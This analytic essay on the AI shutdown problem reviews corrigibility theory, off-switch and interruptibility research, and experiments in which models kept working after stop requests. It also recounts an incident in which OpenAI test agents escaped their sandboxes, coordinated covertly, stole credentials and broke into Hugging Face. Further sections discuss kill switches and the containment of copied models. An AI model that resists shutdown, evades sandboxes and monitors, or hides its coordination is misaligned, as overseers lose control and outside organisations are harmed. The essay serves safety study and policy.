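The best-known reason to expect resistance comes from papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

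1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to keep running.
3. Since a shutdown would end the run, they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and has a 10% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. Disabling the switch would raise that to 95%. A robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee would disable the switch if it had information about the switch, could reach it, and the detour barely lowered its chance of success. If the detour cut that chance to 80%, the robot would leave the switch alone.

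Going from the first step to the second also assumes that the agent has only one goal, or that its other goals don't interfere. Thorstad points out that an agent may also care about respecting people's wishes, and might then accept 85.5%. The argument therefore depends on what else the agent values and how much.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates a mathematical version of the argument with an example by Alexander Turner and colleagues. An agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state where it stays off forever. Only the rooms offer further choices, so for most possible goals the best move is to enter one. But "most" here refers to a count of possible goals, and developers don't pick goals at random.

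### What a shutdown button has to do

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named a property that people would like agents to have. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds new agents.

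The paper studies a shutdown button as the simplest case, and lists five requirements for the agent's goals:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it does its normal job as well as it can.

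The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button, but the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose the agent's task is worth 100 to it and there is a 50% chance of a press. Interfering with the button, in either direction, costs 5 and always works. The agent's average payoff is then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
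|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95 | −5 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | 195 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |

An agent that gets no reward for being shut down will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, while one that gets a large reward will try to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues point out that if the agent seeking shutdown can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

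A reward of exactly 100 works because the agent does equally well either way, which researchers call utility indifference. But if the agent discovers a better way to do its task, worth 150, and the reward stays at 100, the agent gets 125 by leaving the button alone and 145 by preventing the press. The reward therefore has to match the agent's own estimate of what it would lose. Even then, an indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button.

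Soares and colleagues don't favor penalties for tampering either, because an agent that still gains by resisting would look for methods that the definition of tampering doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

Two later proposals change the goal more drastically. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson suggest making shutdown the thing the agent wants, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped its controls. They argue that the risk of such an agent doing harm to get switched off isn't so serious, and it should matter least when the agent can reach its own button without help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no task can outweigh it. That removes the problem of setting the reward,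 but a rule about obeying instructions doesn't by itself stop an agent from discouraging people from giving them.

### The off-switch game

An agent might also accept shutdown because it expects the person at the switch to have information it lacks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can bypass the human and act at once, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0.

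Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

**0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4**

on average. If the robot waits, a human who never makes mistakes allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch in working order, because the human uses it only when that helps.

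Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

**0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e***

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the robot expects more mistakes than that, it does better, by the human's own standards, to bypass the human.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10 and waiting for a faultless human also gives 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the human makes even one mistake in a hundred, waiting gives 9.9 and the robot prefers to act. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the highest error rate at which it still defers falls quickly as its confidence rises:

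| Robot's confidence that the action is good | It defers if the human errs less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | Never |

A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% confident and wrong will treat a competent adult much like the toddler. Making robots doubt everything wouldn't solve this, because a robot with more doubt than the facts justify does less useful work. In their simulations, that loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

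The result depends heavily on the robot sharing the human's goal. Suppose the robot instead earned 10 for completing the action, whether or not the human liked the outcome. Acting would be worth 10 and waiting for the faultless human only 8, because the human would stop the robot a fifth of the time and the robot would gain nothing from the human's judgement.

Uncertainty also helps only if it covers what the designers got wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it is unsure only about how to achieve its goal, and the mistake is in the goal itself.

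The original game has only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate by itself and then decide. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), models the problem as a game in which only the human knows what the action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human send the robot a message, and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. That helps the case for deference, because a robot has more reason to heed a message it can expect to be honest.

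### What interruptions teach an agent

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid being switched off without reasoning about what humans want. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners think the outdoor work is more important.

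One way to keep a robot from learning to avoid or seek interruptions is to treat each one as a forced change in the robot's own behaviour, and to keep it out of what the robot learns about its task. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an agent is safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

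Some standard learning methods already avoid teaching an agent to resist interruption. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth and updates that estimate on the assumption that the agent will take the best available action next, so being forced to do something else doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced, so interruptions lower its estimates of the actions that led to them. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by using the action the agent would have chosen if left alone.

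This lowers the robot's reward, even in the paper's own example. The robot that ignores the rain keeps going outside, where it earns 0.5 on average, when it could earn 0.6 indoors.

The proofs also leave out much that matters for today's agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, aren't safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. Developers mostly use methods of this kind when they train language models by reinforcement. When one server trains several agents, interruptions may change what it learns for all of them, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of a scheduled shutdown, such as one at 2 a.m. every night, where the operator wants the agent to expect the interruption and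 tidy up first. Even if interruptions didn't bias its training, a language model has read a great deal about shutdown and could still work out that being shut down will prevent it from finishing its task.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley starts from assumptions about agents' preferences and proves which agents would interfere with a shutdown button. In the basic setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These choices change only the probability of a press.

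Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts expects to find 10 if it keeps running and 4 if somebody presses its shutdown button. The chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause it. On average, it finds 7 facts by leaving the button alone, 9.4 by trying to prevent the press and 4.6 by trying to cause it, so it tries to prevent the press. If it expected to find more facts if it were shut down, it would try to cause the press.

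The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate averages like this. It requires six weaker conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes it regards as equally good.
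- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers.

Any agent that meets these conditions and prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press.

An agent might have no reason to influence the button if it had no preference between a short life and a long one, but Thornley shows that this is hard for a useful agent. Suppose the fact-finder can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer within each length. If it regards a short life with 3 facts as exactly as good as a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that same long life. So each long life can tie with at most one short life, which allows at most six ties among the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a reason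 to influence the button.

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and effort, but Thornley's last theorem shows that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for more later, may do it anyway. Suppose an agent would give up discovering 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, and regards a shutdown tomorrow as no better than a day without discoveries. It will also give up the 50 facts to avoid the shutdown if that lets it discover the 101. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down, and people want patient agents because most worthwhile projects take time.

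The easiest assumption to reject seems to be that the agent has no aversion to interfering, since developers could train it to have one. Thornley doubts they could be sure of the result, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training. Its aversion might also be too weak to stop it from interfering when the opportunity is unusually valuable.

### No preference between a short life and a long one

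Thornley's own solution drops the assumption, used in counting the 36 pairs, that an agent with no preference between two lives must rate them as equally good. People often can't rank two options that aren't equal. For example, someone may be unable to choose between becoming a teacher and becoming a nurse. An extra $10 a year for teachers probably wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if she rated the two careers as exactly equal.

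*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the agent. The fact-finder would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs were short or both were long. But it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one contained an extra fact. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

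In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to be neutral about how long a game lasts. Each agent collects coins in a small grid world and can change the game's length. The reward shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length, so the agent does best by choosing lengths at random and then collecting as many coins as it can in the time available. A neutrality score measures how evenly the agent chooses. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, and choosing one of them 90% of the time scores about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the maximum for both neutrality and coins collected. They also kept the behaviour in new environments, where they were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut down.

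The coin score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a game of the length it chose, so it ignores the coins the agent could have collected by choosing a longer game. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that always chooses the long game collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent, choosing each game half the time, averages 50.5 and still gets a full score. Thorstad compares this to a tax dodger who reasons that he would rather have kept his money whether or not he goes to jail, so he shouldn't pay. The dodger ignores the fact that not paying affects whether he goes to jail. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

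How much this matters depends on who controls the length of the run. If the operator grants permission to run for short periods and renews it, the agent doesn't need to prefer a longer run, and it is safer if it doesn't try to get one. Indifference to the length of the run would be a more serious problem for an agent that has to keep itself in working order. An agent running a server with a nearly full disk might not clear space, since all it would gain by avoiding the crash is a longer run.

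### What a shutdown request tells the agent

Thorstad's wider objection is that the theorems leave out the moment when somebody asks the agent to stop. A dog will eat something disgusting that he finds on a walk, but he will drop it if told to. The command doesn't change his preferences, which always included what to do if he was told. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that must decide what to do about the button before anyone has told it anything.

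A request carries information. In the off-switch game, the robot started with a 20% chance that its action was bad. Suppose people ask it to stop in 90% of cases when the action is bad and 10% when it is good. A request then raises the chance that the action is bad to

**0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%**

and the average value of going ahead falls from +4 to about −10.8. A robot that wants what people want should now stop, without any special goal about buttons. The case for stopping is stronger still if people can say how worried they are and the possible outcome is a catastrophe.

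The request can also change what the agent cares about in the outcome. An agent that respects people's wishes may not mind touching a button nobody has mentioned, but object to touching it after being told to stop. It then breaks Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button.

Both points apply only to an agent that cares about people's wishes. If the robot is rewarded only for finishing its task, it learns from the request only that somebody is about to get in the way. Thorstad accepts that a defender of the theorems could assume that the agent doesn't care what people want, but says that this assumption needs its own defence. He allows that developers may never build an agent that always does what people want, but it is a much bigger claim that an agent would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned it not to.

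Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar try to supply the missing defence with another theorem, this one about training. They assume that training fixes how an agent behaves in situations it has met and leaves every possibility open in new ones. Swapping the values of two outcomes then turns a goal that favours shutdown in a new situation into one that favours carrying on, and the second goal is at least as likely as the first. As the number of ways to carry on grows, the chance that the agent accepts shutdown becomes very small. Thorstad replies that models do carry lessons over to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never met one.

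He seems right about that theorem, since a model that learned nothing about new situations would be useless for most of the work people now give it. His answer to Thornley is less decisive. Thornley worried that a lesson might carry over imperfectly, or fail when the stakes are unusually high, and examples of models behaving sensibly in ordinary new situations don't rule that out.

Thorstad's argument is also limited to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. He doesn't dispute that some models resist shutdown in some situations. That resistance can be a problem even when nobody's survival is at stake, for example when an operator needs to stop an agent that is deleting the wrong emails.

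### How models respond when told to stop

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some often continued with the task anyway, though results varied widely between models. Clearly telling the models to allow the shutdown eliminated most of this behaviour, but one model still often carried on.

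Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behavior to conflicting instructions. The models had been told to finish the problems, but following another instruction would end the session, and nobody had said which took priority. When the researchers repeated the experiment with instructions that gave the shutdown priority and explained how to comply, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. The models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them, and when the shutdown came after they had finished the problems and so no longer interrupted their work.

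After a thousand trials with no resistance to shutdown, we can be 95% confident that the true rate in that setting is below about 0.3%. The researchers don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings. They also found signs that Gemini suspected a trick or a puzzle, so the experiment is weak evidence of what it would do in a real shutdown.

One commenter on the post argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is doing exactly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and that a clear instruction only outweighs that reasoning for now. Longer and harder training tasks, the commenter said, might strengthen it. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task because of the situation is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the results could be explained without such a tendency. Both are probably right. The behaviour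 fits the first step of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, but an agent that stops protecting its run as soon as its instructions are clarified is much easier to control than the one Bostrom had in mind.

Thorstad complained in June 2026 that so much rested on a single study of a single task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, partly addresses this complaint. The researchers take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at some point and insert a request to stop. The model then chooses what to do next. It can check whether the request carries the trusted operator's digital signature, because otherwise a sensible model might take the request for a prompt injection. The researchers ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models.

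With the signature check available, models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also tried the command-line tasks without the check, and separately hid a false request in files that the agent would read, where the right response was to carry on:

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a false request |
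|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 stopped for only one of the false requests, but without a way to check, it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. Gemini nearly always stopped for genuine requests, but it usually stopped for false ones too, so a stranger could have halted it with a line of text. When Fable 5 could check requests, it obeyed every genuine one in these tasks. When most of these models can't check a request, much of their apparent resistance to shutdown may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking.

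In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. The models' stated reasons were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but these fit the results. In all three settings, models were most likely to stop when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which leaves them nothing to finish.

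The figures for the developers' sessions somewhat overstate resistance, because in about a fifth of the failures the model agreed to stop yet chose the command to postpone. But no model faced a real shutdown, and none could have caused a catastrophe, so Thorstad's main question remains open.

Based on these results, shutdown requests should carry a signature that agents can check and should say that the task is cancelled. Operators should also have a forced kill as a backup, because if they sent a signed request to 200 agents that behaved like the average model in the command-line tests, about seven would keep working.

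## What does it take to stop an AI system that runs in many places?

A forced kill ends a process on one machine, but a large AI system can run as hundreds of agents on machines that belong to several companies. To stop it, people have to find every copy and reach whoever controls the machine each copy runs on. The best-documented attempt so far is OpenAI's response in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

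### The OpenAI incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own runs. Agents got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet and looked for the answers, which they guessed might be on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, took part between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

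The first warning came much earlier, around 26 May, when a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an internal package server as a message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. The work continued. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic crashed the server, responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early the next morning. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were back on the internet by a different route.

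The delays, with times in UTC, were as follows:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Team sees odd activity, about 26 May | Staff take the server offline, 5 July | About 40 days |
| Rebuilt server starts, 6 July, 01:16 | Agents regain internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | 47 hours |
| Agents regain internet access | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July, 16:07 | 3 days 16 hours |
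| First command on Hugging Face's servers | Decisive alert at OpenAI, 19 July, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
| Decisive alert | Staff begin stopping the tests, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Staff begin stopping the tests | Staff report the model family shut down, by 23 July | About 4 days |
| Staff begin stopping the tests | Staff shut down one more version, 29 July | About 10 days |

The longest delay was between seeing the odd activity and acting on it. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning and the stop on 19 July, and an instant kill switch would have saved five and a half hours, less than half a per cent of that time. After the rebuild, detection took eleven and a half days, longer than any other step. OpenAI is now adding decoys to its research network as tripwires. The agents collected and shared almost any credential they could use, so a decoy credential would probably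 have exposed them much sooner.

In the last five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Under OpenAI's current 30-minute rule, staff would probably have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read those secrets.

Checking that everything had stopped took another ten days. On 20 July, staff blocked the test from running, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They also cut research jobs off from outside networks. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of the models derived from it. Four days later, staff shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI had missed it at first, even though it was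 one of the company's own models on systems the company controlled.

When a system runs as many copies, even a very reliable stop command can leave some running. If the command has a 99.9% chance of stopping each of 1,200 copies, and failures are independent, the chance of stopping them all is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. It is therefore safer to cut off something that all the copies share, such as the service that runs the model, and then check for any that are still running.

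Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to become administrators again.

### Who controls each stop

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into levels, from the chips and buildings that a system needs to the software and connections through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who can carry out the stop. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe a similar ladder of responses that ends with cutting the electricity, the least precise and most costly step. Combining the two gives roughly this picture:

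| Level | Who controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Developer or cloud provider | Revoke one agent's credentials | Suspend a whole company's account |
| Model | Developer | Stop one version | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Network | Network companies, internet exchanges, data-centre owners | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Data centre | The site's operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the building |
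| Electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Cut off one site | Cut off a region |

The right level of intervention depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account or block the address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once and much more coordination.

Any of these stops can fail. The agent may hold credentials that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on machines the developer doesn't control. The data centre's operator may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach. Blocking the network means contacting many private companies, and one missed connection may be enough to keep the agent running.

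The levels can also fail together, as redundant switches can. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive the people who would order a shutdown, falsify the monitoring data they rely on and compromise the computers that would carry out the order. If all the early steps fail together, the system may have caused this deliberately.

### One case, four questions

A real case makes Feldgoise and colleagues' questions for anyone ordering a shutdown easier to understand. On the evening of 11 July, OpenAI's agents had a control program running on several of Hugging Face's servers.

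The models ran at OpenAI, and the control program ran at Hugging Face. The agents also relayed traffic through a customer's account at Modal, a cloud company, and kept stolen credentials in somebody's account at a storage company that OpenAI doesn't name. The incident involved four organisations, but the models at OpenAI made all the decisions.

The least disruptive stop would have been for OpenAI to end the ExploitGym runs, which would have lost only one unfinished test. The control program, which fetched its orders from a public dataset every five seconds, would have kept running, but no agent would have been left to write new orders. Hugging Face could also have deleted the dataset, cutting the program off from its controllers much as a botnet takedown does. This would have been weaker, because the agents still had their original way in and could have installed another program.

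Hugging Face found the intrusion but didn't know whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI, which had the better way to stop them, didn't know it needed to use it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether any OpenAI data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognised them. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also found that identifying the source was a key need.

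To be sure the shutdown had worked, OpenAI had to confirm that no runs remained, and Hugging Face had to remove the control program and replace every credential the agents had read. A lack of network activity would not have been enough proof, since a later agent could have picked up a stolen key and started again.

These questions are hard to answer during such a fast attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That averages nearly five a minute, so about 150 more could happen during a half-hour phone call to find the right person. Companies need to exchange emergency contacts before an incident.

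### When the weights have been copied

OpenAI could end this incident because it controlled the model weights. It moved them into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began replacing the keys that protected them. These steps would not have affected a copy on somebody else's computers.

Once a model's weights have been copied, the developer's switch stops only the developer's own machines. To stop a copy running elsewhere, people have to rely on whoever runs it, or on the cloud provider, network company or data centre it depends on. The copy may be hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues note that the sites that could run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

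Like a theft, an open release puts copies of a model outside its developer's control. The developer can take down the download page but can't recall copies people already have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the incident. If one of them misbehaved in the same way, no developer could shut down every copy.

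If the system can copy itself, defenders are also in a race. Let *D* be the average time a running copy takes to start another, and *T* the average time defenders take to find and stop one. Each copy then leaves about *T*/*D* successors, and the total shrinks only if

**T < D**

If each copy starts another once a day, defenders must find and stop copies in less than a day on average. After the rebuild, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice what its agents were doing. A system that doubled every day for that long would grow from one copy to about 2,900. Large models need expensive machines, which should slow this growth a lot. OpenAI also doesn't report that its agents copied any weights. But Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

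A developer can also lose control of a model through an ordinary contract. Colgan and colleagues imagine a company that licenses a model's weights, adapts them for hacking work and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals. The developer can't stop the agent, and the company doesn't know it should, because the agent sends it false logs that show nothing wrong.

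The data centre's operator could still shut the machines down, but might refuse without a court order. Cutting grid power might not work, because backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues therefore call a grid shutdown a weak backstop at best.

### Switches built into chips

A switch built into the chip could stop a copied model no matter who holds the weights. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid "operating license", as Axios reports. If the licence had to be renewed regularly, it would act as a kind of dead man's switch. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among several controls for data centres. It also lists limits on the connections between chips, and outside measurements that reveal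 what kind of work the chips are doing.

Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that such switches could be costly for American chipmakers and make computing more expensive worldwide. Users in the United States and abroad would also worry that the US government could shut down their computers unilaterally. That fear is reasonable, and an intruder who gained control of the licensing system could also stop every chip that depended on it.

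The proposal also needs time and cooperation. The think tank says today's technology would have to be hardened against sophisticated attempts to bypass it, and countries would have to agree to put it in all the most advanced chips. Older chips without the switch would keep working. The idea deserves more work despite Castro's objections, because a chip licence is one of the few proposed controls that could still stop a model after its weights had spread. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends tracking where large numbers of chips are, which would be useful with or without a licence system.

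### Stopping a rogue AI everywhere

If dangerous copies of an AI system had spread around the world, stopping them one site at a time might be too slow. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It considered only an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

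The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would also protect many of the targets. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength. The attack could cripple the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

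Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Governments could make the largest network companies withdraw the routing information that tells traffic where to go. This would require control of nearly all those companies, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- They could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need them.
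- They could physically disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges, and large companies also have private connections.

Vermeer thinks the first two might be feasible, at least temporarily, and the second seems more practical. He judges that a complete physical disconnection could not be done quickly enough to be useful. All three would severely disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services, and none would remove the AI from machines it had already reached. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

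The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI's main advantage is that its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But it might need so much independence to win that people couldn't control it. The vermin would ideally have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

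Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so preventing such a crisis is extremely important. This conclusion is persuasive for measures that one country improvises in an emergency. It applies less to a response that governments and companies have planned together, because he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. He thinks advance coordination could make other options available.

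### Is containment more important than a switch?

Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, declares the kill switch dead and says containment isn't. A simple calculation shows how the two compare. Let *b* be the chance that an agent escapes during a test, *F* the damage it does before anyone could react, *r* the damage per hour after that, and *t* the number of hours until somebody stops it. The expected loss per test is

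**b × (F + r × t)**

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping, and an escape causes $50,000 of immediate damage plus $10,000 for each hour the agent keeps running. If stopping it takes 20 hours, the expected loss is $2,500. Stopping it ten times faster reduces the expected loss to $700, while containment that makes escapes ten times rarer reduces it to $250. Doing both reduces it to $70. Containment helps more because it also reduces the expected immediate damage.

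The immediate damage from an escape can be serious. A booby-trapped file that an agent uploaded on 11 July made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets within three minutes. Containment also keeps the incident within one organisation, where one person can stop it. After an escape, stopping it may depend on several companies that have never been in contact.

But containment failed at OpenAI, and it failed again two days after the repair. The agents' activity on 19 July ended because staff stopped the runs. Smith is right that containment should come first, but a company that relied only on containment would have had no way to end this incident.

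OpenAI is building new shutdown tools and now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product reduced the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task to less than a hundredth of the usual rate in research tests. This takes little effort, but it depends on the model's cooperation, so it can't replace shutdown tools or isolation.

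### When other people depend on the system

A broad stop also harms people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that restricting a service by nationality alone is difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company therefore cut off every customer, including Americans. Within days, more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding a reversal, according to Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026).

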